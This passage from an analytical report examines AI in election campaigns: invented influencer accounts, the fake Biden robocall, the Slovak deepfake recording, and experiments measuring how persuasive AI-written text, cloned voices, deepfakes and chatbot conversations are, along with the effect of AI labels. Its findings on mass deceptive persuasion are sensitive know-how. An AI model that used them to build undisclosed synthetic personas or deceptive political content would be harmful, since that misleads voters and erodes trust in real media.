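The formula uses a single average effect per impression, so it does not account for who is speaking or how long the viewer has known them. If the creator experiment's result holds, the effect of a political post depends partly on the posts before it. The 48 or so food and fashion videos that participants watched may have contributed to that effect, although none of them would count as political content. An account with a loyal following also depends less on luck with the ranking system, because its followers are more likely to see the next post.

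AI could help somebody build such an account. An invented person can post every day and costs a few dollars a video. Jessica Foster gathered a million followers with about 50 posts, far fewer than the average of 192 videos that each political creator in the experiment published over the study period. Whoever made her succeeded by finding a character that people wanted to look at, not by posting a lot.

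The networks with hundreds of accounts are a poor way to build trust, however. On one of the TikTok accounts, the avatar's appearance changed six times in 37 videos. Another avatar, which Trump reposted, had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the next day. The makers seem to be testing variations the way advertisers test ads, but it is hard for followers to get attached to an avatar that keeps changing.

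Platforms also cut such relationships short. TikTok said it was removing the 304 accounts, and Emily Hart lost hers. AFP's *Fervent and fake* reported that an AI soldier who posed alongside Trump had nearly a million followers when her account was suspended. An undisclosed AI personality can lose its whole audience at any time if it is investigated, whereas a human creator who follows the rules can build on the same audience for years. Even without a suspension, followers who learn the truth may feel cheated. Participants in the creator experiment followed real people, so it can't show whether the bond would survive that discovery.

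For now, it seems more likely that a few invented personalities will gain real influence than that many will. Campaigns can instead hire human creators, who already have their audiences' trust, and give them AI tools.

### The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

A synthetic voice can draw on the trust people already have in the person it imitates. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered calls from what sounded like Joe Biden. The voice told them to save their vote for the general election in November, as though voting in the primary would stop them from voting again. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

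Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call. He had done paid work for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording, which cost $1 to make. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Kramer later said he had spent $500 in all, which works out to 2 to 10 cents a call. That isn't cheap compared with the 2.5 cents per impression in the earlier ad examples, but each call rang someone's phone.

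The legal consequences cost far more than the calls:

- In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent in advance.
- In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, a company that had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.
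- In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million.
- In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all the criminal charges, which included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it.

There is no sign that the call changed turnout, but a small change would be impossible to detect. About 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary, and Biden won roughly 64% of the vote as a write-in candidate. To cut turnout by 1%, the call would have had to keep about 1,240 people at home. That is one in 20 recipients if 25,000 calls went out, or one in four if 5,000 did. Earlier primaries aren't useful comparisons, because 2020 was an open contest with many candidates and 2012 had an unopposed president on the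 ballot.

News coverage then reached many more people than the call had, informing them that the message was fake and, in effect, reminding them of the primary. Any effect on turnout could have gone in either direction.

### The recording before Slovakia's election

The Slovak recording is often cited as the deepfake that may have swung a national election. It appeared on 28 September 2023, two days before the vote. In it, voices like those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation.

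The recording's timing made it harder to answer, because Slovak law imposes a campaign silence that restricts what parties and broadcasters can say in the 48 hours before a vote. Facebook's rule against manipulated media at the time covered video but not sound. The recording spread on Facebook and Telegram and in forwarded messages, so no complete count of listeners exists. Many people who heard it also heard that it was false.

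Two days later Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, came first with 22.9%, and Progressive Slovakia came second with 18.0%. The recording attracted suspicion because some late polls, and exit polls on the day, had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but polls are often wrong by a few points when several parties have similar support. No survey compared people who heard the recording with similar people who had not.

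The vote totals put some limits on the speculation. Smer won about 681,000 votes and Progressive Slovakia about 533,000, a gap of 148,000. If the recording only made people leave Progressive Slovakia for smaller parties or stay at home, it would have had to drive away more than a fifth of the party's supporters in two days to change who came first. If they had all switched to Smer, 74,000 would have been enough, but surely few voters moved directly from a liberal, pro-European party to Fico's. A smaller effect is possible, and could matter in a closer race. The case is therefore weak evidence that one well-timed fake can decide an election, and it doesn't show whether volume matters because it involved a single recording.

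### Synthetic voices that don't hide

Politicians have also used cloned voices openly, including when they could not speak themselves. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison during the campaign for the February 2024 election. In December 2023, his party broadcast a four-minute speech in his cloned voice, based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. Captions labelled the voice as AI-generated. The speech was part of an online rally that lasted about five hours and drew more than 4.5 million views despite internet disruptions. After the vote, the party also released an AI-generated victory speech. Candidates the party backed had to run as independents but won more seats than any other group.

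Nobody can say how much the speeches contributed. Khan had millions of devoted supporters before anyone cloned his voice, and many were angry about his imprisonment. But the case fits the evidence on trust, because the cloned voice had the authority of a man listeners already knew. AI made possible speeches that prison would otherwise have prevented, which is a different advantage from producing more of them.

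Brazil had a similar case in July 2026. An AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest for plotting against democracy, appeared at the launch of his son Flávio's presidential campaign, as Brito and Magalhaes (2026) reported in *Brazil’s Bolsonaro is barred from this year’s election*. The avatar called him "imprisoned and silenced" and asked delegates to welcome Flávio, according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts*.

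India's 2024 general election is the clearest example of high volume. Parties and candidates cloned their own voices and used software to phone voters, often greeting them by name. Wired reported that more than 50 million of these calls were made in the two months before voting began, a figure it got from two large business messaging companies. India had about 970 million registered voters, so this was only about one call for every 19 of them. It is unknown how many people listened or whether they voted differently.

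The Indian calls were mostly recordings with the name changed, but "Ashley", an AI phone volunteer in Pennsylvania, could hold a conversation. Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress, began using it in December 2023, and it called thousands of voters in its first weekend. It could answer questions about her positions in many languages and talk to any number of voters at once. It told people that it was an AI, and its maker, a start-up called Civox, gave it a robotic voice so that nobody would mistake it for a person. Daniels lost the Democratic primary the following April, but she had several rivals and limited money, so her loss is little evidence of whether Ashley helped or hurt.

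There is little evidence of AI calling on the Indian scale since 2024. American candidates pay for AI calling and texting tools, but their spending records don't show how many voters the tools contacted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns experimented with AI that texts voters during the 2026 midterms, mainly to hear from more voters than before and sometimes to persuade them.

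### Why a call is different from a post

Unlike TikTok or Instagram, a phone network has no ranking system that can hold back a dull message. If a campaign places 100,000 calls, about 100,000 phones ring, and they belong to voters it chose in the district where it needs them. Reach therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of calls. But a call reaches only one household and can't go viral, so reaching ten times as many households takes ten times as many calls.

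The answer rate limits how many conversations a campaign can have. Suppose one in ten people picks up, so 100,000 calls produce 10,000 conversations. If one campaign doubles its calls and the answer rate stays the same, it gets 20,000. But if every campaign doubles its calls and the answer rate falls to 4%, the 200,000 calls produce only 8,000. In general, a campaign that multiplies its calls by *v* gains nothing once the answer rate has fallen to 1/*v* of what it was.

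That fall is realistic. The response rate to the Pew Research Center's typical telephone surveys of Americans fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, before campaigns had AI phone volunteers. Unwanted calls probably contributed, along with caller ID and mobile phones. Each extra call can also hurt other campaigns, including those with human volunteers, because they can't reach people who have stopped answering unknown numbers. A campaign in the last week before an election has little reason to avoid this harm.

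## Survey experiments: does AI-made content persuade as well as human-made content?

A campaign that loses some attention by using AI can still benefit overall if its AI-made messages persuade as well as human-made ones. In the earlier formula, *p* is the effect per impression of AI-made items relative to human-made ones. Most of the evidence about *p* comes from survey experiments.

### How researchers measure persuasion

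Most of these experiments follow the design of the Swayable ad tests, with an extra group. Researchers randomly assign people to see a human-made message, an AI-made message or a placebo, such as a non-political video, and ask everyone the same questions right afterwards. The effect of each message is the difference between its group's average answer and the placebo group's.

Suppose 40% of the placebo group support a candidate, compared with 42% of people who saw a human-made ad and 41.6% of people who saw an AI-made one. The human-made ad's effect is 2 percentage points and the AI-made ad's is 1.6, so *p* is 1.6/2 = 0.8.

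Chance can easily hide a gap as small as the 0.4 points in this example. With 1,000 people in each group, luck alone can produce a difference of about 4 points. Researchers would need roughly 240,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the gap, or far fewer if they ask for opinions both before and after the message. Still, "no significant difference" between AI-made and human-made content often means only that the experiment was too small to detect a modest one.

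Survey respondents also pay more attention to a message than people scrolling through a feed. This distorts *p* only if AI-made and human-made content lose different shares of their effect outside the survey. For example, if an AI clip persuades attentive viewers as well as a human-made one but 30% fewer people keep watching it, *p* is 1 in the survey and 0.7 in the feed.

### AI-written text

Early experiments tested whether readers could recognise AI-written text and whether they believed it. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes two of them. Kreps and colleagues found that readers considered AI-written news articles at least as credible as human-written ones. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people tweets by real users and by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Participants couldn't tell which was which,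 and they were slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. Neither result shows that AI-written text persuades people, since a reader can find an article credible without changing their opinion.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of persuasion in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six real articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two with the main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three versions. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans rated how far they agreed with the articles' main claims. Each person read articles about two of the claims and rated the other four without reading an article about them, which provided the comparison group.

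The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published percentages:

| What people had read | Agreed with the claim | Rise (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% | | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | |
| GPT-3 articles, all versions | 43.5% | 19.1 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3 articles, after a person improved the instructions | 46.4% | 22.0 | 0.96 |
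| The same, keeping only the best of three versions | 52.7% | 28.3 | 1.23 |

A little human work removed most of GPT-3's disadvantage. But the last row is too favourable to AI. The researchers chose the best versions using the same answers they used to measure the effect, so some of those versions probably scored well by chance. The human-written side also had only one version per topic to choose from.

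The effects were large because the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, which few readers would already have had a view on. Voters know much more about presidential candidates, and the campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed moved support in the 2020 race by less than one point on average.

The original human-written articles were also weak. They contained typing and grammar mistakes, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. A professional campaign writer would be harder to match. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and campaigns now use much better models. Wack and colleagues tested articles that a Russian-linked site had also rewritten with GPT-3 and found much the same result, with a *p* close to 1.

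*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared AI-written and human-written messages. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. That interval is wide relative to the small effect of a single message. If a typical human-written message moved opinion by 0.1 standard deviations, the interval would allow an AI-written message to be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.9 times as persuasive (*p*).

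*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's pooled analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators had equal effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI had less effect on what people said they intended to do. Many of these experiments were not about elections.

### Tailored messages

Cheap production lets a campaign write a different message for every kind of voter. If tailored messages persuade better, greater volume would raise *p* as well as *v*.

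To test this, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 argue against Americans' own views. One experiment was about immigration (1,862 people) and the other about teachers' political views in schools (1,819 people). Besides the control groups, there were four versions:

- a single generic argument;
- a single argument that drew on the participant's characteristics and opinions;
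- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the participant's own reasons for changing position.

The persuasive versions shifted opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and willingness to vote for a candidate with the matching position by about as much. Tailoring and dialogue did no better than the generic argument. The interview often did worst, and on immigration it had no clear effect.

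The smallest difference the experiments could reliably detect was about 1.5 to 2 points, around half the size of the messages' effects. Tailoring could therefore have made the messages a quarter more persuasive without being reliably detected. Argyle and colleagues included no human-written message, so their results don't measure *p*.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough data to detect a small gain from tailoring. AI models shifted opinion by 8 to 11 points in conversations with British adults. Giving the models information about the participant added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), which made them about 5% more persuasive.

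*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports more favourable results. People rated AI-written political messages higher when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians who used them. When the message was liberal instead of conservative, a liberal participant would have given about $2 more out of $100 than someone one standard deviation less liberal. But as Simon and Altay warn, ratings of this kind tend to exaggerate persuasion.

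A 5% gain is small compared with what a campaign can get by testing. In the earlier calculation, testing ten versions and showing the winner to everybody made the ad 39% more effective than average, even with a noisy test. Tailoring also requires getting each version to the right voters, which often means paying more per impression. A campaign with fifty AI-made versions of an ad probably gains more by looking for the strongest one than by matching each to an audience.

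### AI-assisted ads and synthetic voices

Few experiments have tested AI in finished campaign ads, and two of them come from organisations with an interest in campaign technology. Higher Ground Labs funds and supports Democratic and progressive political technology companies. Grow Progress sells ad testing and used its own tool in its experiment.

*AI and Political Ad Content* (Higher Ground Labs, 2024) tested 15 short video and image ads on abortion, which agencies made for the study in August 2024 to influence the presidential vote. The ads fell into four groups by how much AI they used. The final analysis covered 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states, including a placebo group. Higher Ground Labs concluded that AI-assisted ads could perform as well as human-made ones, but did not do so consistently. Ads that used more AI did progressively better, and teams with more AI expertise matched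 the best human-made ads while saving money or time. The study found no backlash against AI.

This result makes a large loss of persuasion unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. If the respondents were split evenly, about 2,400 people saw each ad. Before any adjustment for people's earlier opinions, the margin of error would be nearly 3 points for comparing two ads and about 1.5 points for comparing groups of ads. The average presidential ad in the Swayable archive moved support by 0.8 points, so an AI ad that was 20% weaker would move it by 0.16 points less.

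Differences in skill between the agencies could also explain why more AI gave better results, and so could chance. Each level of AI use had only about four ads, and ads vary widely in effect even when made with the same methods. With the spread that Hewitt and colleagues measured, the average effects of two sets of four ads would typically differ by around a third by chance alone.

#### The voice experiment

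Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* isolated the effect of the narrator's voice. The agency Trilogy Interactive made two ads for the study in August 2023, one about drug prices and one about abortion. Each ad had four versions with the same video and a different narrator: a woman, a man, a synthetic female voice or a synthetic male voice. Each respondent saw one version or a placebo ad.

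The drug-price ad generally worked. The table averages the two human voices and the two synthetic ones:

| Effect of the drug-price ad (points) | Human voices | Synthetic voices | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for Democrats | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Trusting Democrats on prescription drugs | 8 | 8.5 | 1.06 |
| Linking Democrats with lower drug prices | 15.5 | 12 | 0.77 |

The two synthetic voices had very different effects, which the averages don't show. The male voice raised support for Democrats by 9 points, as much as the best human narrator, while the female voice raised it by only 1. The female voice therefore accounts for AI's whole disadvantage, and a campaign that tested both would have dropped it.

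The abortion ad had little overall effect with any narrator, so a ratio would be meaningless. Among men, it reduced support for Democrats by 5 or 6 points with a human voice and by 11 or 14 with a synthetic one. Among women, the synthetic voices did slightly better than the human ones on average, raising support by 10 or 11 points. Grow Progress treated the backlash among men as statistically significant, but it published no sample sizes or margins of error. The effects are suspiciously large, since a 15-second ad that wins a party 9 points would be several times as effective as the average ad in the Swayable archive. Synthetic voices have improved since 2023, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of voice can matter than that AI voices are worse.

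### Deepfakes

Barari, Lucas and Munger made their own deepfakes for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, working with industry partners and a professional actor. They ran their experiments in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a sketch by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad against her or nothing extra. The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video made people like Warren less, but not significantly more than the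 other fakes or the attack ad did.

The comparison with the attack ad matters most for a campaign, because inventing a scandal gains it little if a legal and truthful ad does the same damage. The feed format also makes the experiment more realistic than one that shows a single video by itself.

#### The Utah study

A more recent study reached a conclusion that sounds much more alarming. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, a report from Utah Valley University, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) found that deepfakes influenced potential voters as effectively as real videos. The 632 participants said how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, watched either a real or a synthetic video for or against it, and then answered again.

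The team filmed two researchers reading the same script, then used AI to put one person's face and voice on the other. TechBuzz News (2026) reported that the work took a weekend on an old laptop. Viewers of the real and synthetic videos changed their answers by similar amounts. Of those who saw a synthetic video, 58.7% thought it was real and 16.4% identified it as fake.

The study has three weaknesses as evidence about persuasion:

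- It had no placebo group, so some of the change may come from people simply answering differently the second time.
- The researchers ignored the direction of each change. If half the viewers move one point towards a video's position and half move one point away, the average change by this measure is one point, although the video has won nobody over on balance.
- The sample was small. With about 316 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That is twice as large as the shift to the left that people in the creator experiment showed after months of following political creators.

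#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two teams' findings are compatible. Both found synthetic video about as effective as what they compared it with, but their comparisons differed. Barari and colleagues compared it with other fakes and an attack ad, so their result suggests that deepfakes are not unusually effective. Amacher and colleagues compared it with a genuine recording of the same speech, so their result suggests that fakes work as well as real footage.

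The gap between 42% and 58.7% also comes largely from how plausible the content was. The Warren deepfake showed a well-known politician in a scandal, while the Utah videos showed a stranger reading an argument about housing, which gave viewers little reason to be suspicious. In Utah, 56.5% of all guesses were that the video was real, so participants accepted the synthetic videos at least as readily as the genuine ones. The 2026 videos were probably better made too.

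Another experiment by Barari and colleagues supports the point about plausibility. When people tried to pick out fakes among eight clips, 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% spotted one in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial remark about her opponent's tax plan. This limits what a deepfake can achieve, because the most damaging claims are the easiest to doubt. It also suggests that a synthetic opponent repeating remarks close to his real ones, as in Paxton's ad about Talarico, would be harder to recognise as fake than one making outlandish remarks.

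Fakes can do harm beyond the person they show. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an early experiment with a synthetic Barack Obama. Viewers of deceptive edits were no more likely to believe that he had insulted Trump than people who also saw the explanation, but they were much more likely to be unsure whether the video was real. Barari and colleagues found similar doubts about authentic footage. Only 58% of Democrats accepted a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19 as real, compared with 81% of Republicans. If synthetic videos make voters doubt real ones, a campaign's AI clips could cause a spreading backlash that the formula leaves out.

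### How large *p* probably is

For text, *p* is probably close to 1 when a person checks the output, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.2. The lower end matches unselected GPT-3 articles, which are worse than what campaigns can now produce. The upper end matches the best of several versions, which overstates AI's typical performance. For video and voices, the best guess is also about 1, but the evidence is much thinner and *p* could be as low as 0.6. These estimates apply to people who pay attention, and mostly to those who don't know that AI made the message. Disclosure may lower them (see the section on labels).

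In the earlier example, 200 AI videos replaced 20 ordinary ones and total views rose by half, so the campaign gained as long as *p* stayed above two thirds. Most of the estimates are above that. The exception is the 0.63 for voting intention in the voice experiment, which came from one weak voice.

The same range of *p* makes little difference to the total effect of what candidates actually put out. Suppose an AI-made item gets 7% fewer impressions than a human-made one, as the engagement studies suggest, and *p* is only 0.8. The AI-made item then has 74% of the human-made item's effect. If all the AI-made items that the detectors flagged were extra ones, the candidates' total effect rose by about 5%. If they all replaced human-made items, it fell by under 2%. A campaign would need about 1.34 AI-made items to match the effect of each human-made item it dropped.

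### Conversations persuade more than ads

AI chatbots that argue with people one at a time have produced much larger effects than AI-made ads or articles. In three experiments with 76,977 responses, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in 2025 and later in *Science*, British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Some people instead read a 200-word message from the same kind of model. Conversations had a larger effect than the written messages, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o (41%) and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 (52%). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

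This doesn't necessarily conflict with Argyle and colleagues, who found no gain from dialogue. A 41% advantage over an effect of 2.5 to 4 points is only 1.0 to 1.6 points, which their experiments could have missed.

The best-known comparison with ads comes from a study in *Nature*. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, talking with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were even larger in Canada and Poland.

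The ad figures came from earlier experiments with other people in other years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared video and chatbots directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found a smaller ratio. In August 2025, they randomly assigned people to watch a 30- to 60-second video or talk to a chatbot, both arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3, or 1.5 times as much. A comparison on the minimum wage gave a ratio of about 2.3, but the researchers took the video's effect from an earlier experiment because a technical fault had left their own video blank.

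Chatbots also persuade better than people who argue by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and human persuaders discuss British policy questions with thousands of participants:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
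| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Articles by AI and human writers were also about equally persuasive at similar lengths. A 15-second ad is too short for the extra facts that give a chatbot its lead.

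#### Volume of posts and volume of conversations

These results don't mean that AI-made posts or ads have a *p* of 1.5 or 4. One post may reach ten people or ten million, whereas each conversation reaches at most one voter, and only if that voter takes part.

Posts were already easy to write before AI, and attention was scarce. Conversations, however, required a person on each side, so a million nine-minute conversations would take campaign volunteers 150,000 hours. A chatbot can hold them all at the same time. AI could therefore increase the number of conversations much more than the number of posts, up to the number of voters willing to talk.

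Campaign chatbots may reach few voters they could persuade, because the people who reply are likely to be supporters already, whereas participants in the experiments had signed up for paid studies. Conversations also take a lot of the voter's time. In the *Science* study, 200-word messages, which take about a minute to read, moved opinion by about 7 points. Conversations took about nine times as long and moved it by about 10 points.

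A campaign can roughly estimate how much a chatbot conversation is worth. An ad in a survey has perhaps 100 times the effect of one showing on television. If a conversation has four times the effect of an ad in a survey, and is just as effective outside the survey, it is worth about 400 ordinary impressions, or $10 at $25 per thousand. If it has only 1.5 times the effect, as in the direct comparison, it is worth less than $4. Both figures are too high, because real voters get distracted, leave early or avoid the subject. Hiding the persuasion may not help, judging by the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots can also prompt people to act, and a campaign may value a donation or a new volunteer far more than a small change of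 opinion.

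## Labels and surveys: what happens when voters know it is AI

The estimates of *p* so far come mostly from people who did not know that AI had made what they saw. Experiments with people who do know show that belief in the message, its persuasive effect and opinions of the sender, when measured separately, can each change without the others.

### Labels on written arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

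The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The study therefore can't rule out that the label made the messages up to about 18% less persuasive or 20% more persuasive. Readers did take in the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

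The test was fairly favorable to AI because the label called the model an expert, the arguments relied on facts rather than personal stories, and the policies did not divide clearly along party lines. Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human label, which matters in elections because older people vote more.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested AI labels on a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Labeling a news article about a proposed policy made readers rate the article as less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy, but it did not change their support for the policy. Readers can apparently judge an article less accurate because of an AI label and still be persuaded by its argument.

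### Labels on campaign ads

Campaigns use ads to win votes as well as agreement, so viewers judge the candidate along with the message. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation tested this with a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promoted himself and criticised his opponent. One version used no AI, and another used the same script with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions for the candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Different respondents saw each version with or without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

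Approval of the message fell sharply when the notice appeared. Viewers paid more attention to the ad from then on, but they used that attention to scrutinise it. In the formula, a label like this could raise *e*, if more people keep watching, while lowering *p*, so engagement figures alone would make the labelled ad look successful.

The notice also reduced trust in the ad that contained no AI, so the loss of trust comes at least partly from being told about AI, whatever the quality of the pictures. Research summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) suggests one reason, which is that people who saw an AI label on a headline assumed that AI had written the whole text. A campaign that used AI for three seconds of background footage may therefore lose as much trust as if the whole ad were synthetic.

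Disclaimers in large type measurably lowered trust, while many viewers missed those in small type. AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* (2026), the announcement of a conference session on the study, also says that voters sometimes do not see disclaimers. Viewers who knew less about AI lost more trust than those who knew it well.

The study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because Campaigns & Elections did not report the number of respondents or how many points approval fell. The association's members make political ads and have an interest in lighter labelling rules, but the study's finding agrees with an earlier experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which had no such interest.

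The New York researchers showed about 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some with AI labels. Participants rated how truthful the ad was, how trustworthy the candidate was and how likely they were to vote for that candidate (Slashdot, *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*). The labels made candidates seem less trustworthy and less appealing. In attack ads, the labels hurt the attacker more than the target (Engadget, *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*).

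Studies of AI labels on commercial ads have had mixed results. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports an analysis of eight studies in which disclosure cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. If 10% of people normally clicked, that would be a loss of about a fifth of clicks, and the share lost would be larger if fewer people normally clicked. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of label on video ads and found no decline on any measure. The firm's researchers limited that conclusion to well-made ads.

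### How an attack can work and still hurt the attacker

An attack ad affects opinions of both the target and the attacker. An AI label gives viewers a reason to doubt what the ad shows about the target and to blame the attacker for showing it. That blame can hurt the attacker more than the labeled ad hurts the target.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers doubted the videos but still thought less of both politicians, and fact-checks did not undo all of the harm.

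Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, also found that many participants relied on a deepfake video when judging guilt, even though the researchers had warned them that it was fake. The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. The videos showed people apparently confessing to crimes or moral failings, and one featured an invented local politician talking in a bar. The effect may be weaker for well-known politicians, because viewers knew nothing else about the people in these videos.

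An invented example combines the two effects. Without a label, an attack ad lowers the opponent's support by 3 points and the attacker's by 1, because some viewers dislike negative ads, so the attacker gains 2 points on the opponent. With a label, the opponent loses only 2 points and the attacker loses 3, so the attacker ends up a point worse off against the opponent. In a primary with three candidates, the third would benefit most from the labeled ad.

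This result may depend on who sponsors the ad. When a super PAC pays, viewers may blame the group rather than the candidate it supports. That would make labelled attacks safer for outside groups than for campaigns, although the New York experiment tested only ads by candidates.

### What AI outreach costs the sender

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* has the most detailed measurements of what a campaign loses when voters know it is using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran the same experiment with 1,800 people in the United Kingdom in February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States in March. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then imagined that a campaign with the opposite position had contacted them about it.

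The researchers varied two things at random. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and it either offered information and answered questions or openly tried to change the person's mind. Participants then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each change moved the average rating:

| Rating | Chatbot instead of human, US | Chatbot instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
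|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom of choice | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

\* Not statistically significant.

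Using a chatbot damaged the organisation's standing more than openly trying to persuade people did. The American figure of 0.55 is about 0.4 standard deviations, a substantial effect for a change of one or two words in a short description. The rating was based on four statements, including that the organisation was untrustworthy and that it harmed the causes it supported.

In Britain, the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade people partly overlapped, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected a persuasive chatbot to provoke an especially strong reaction. The chatbot worsened views of the organisation by about 0.63 points when it only offered information and by about 0.33 when it tried to persuade. Campaigns that use AI for harmless tasks, such as answering questions about policy, may therefore lose more goodwill than they expect.

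People disapproved of the chatbot but were no less willing to talk to it. Average willingness was below the middle of the scale in both countries, so few were keen to hear from the other side in any form. British participants who tended to avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot than other British participants, perhaps because arguing with software is less awkward. People who saw AI as risky penalised organisations more for using it.

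The study measured how participants expected to feel about a campaign they already opposed, and the loss may be smaller when the message comes from their own side. Nobody talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether knowing about the AI would have made its arguments less convincing.

### What voters say in surveys

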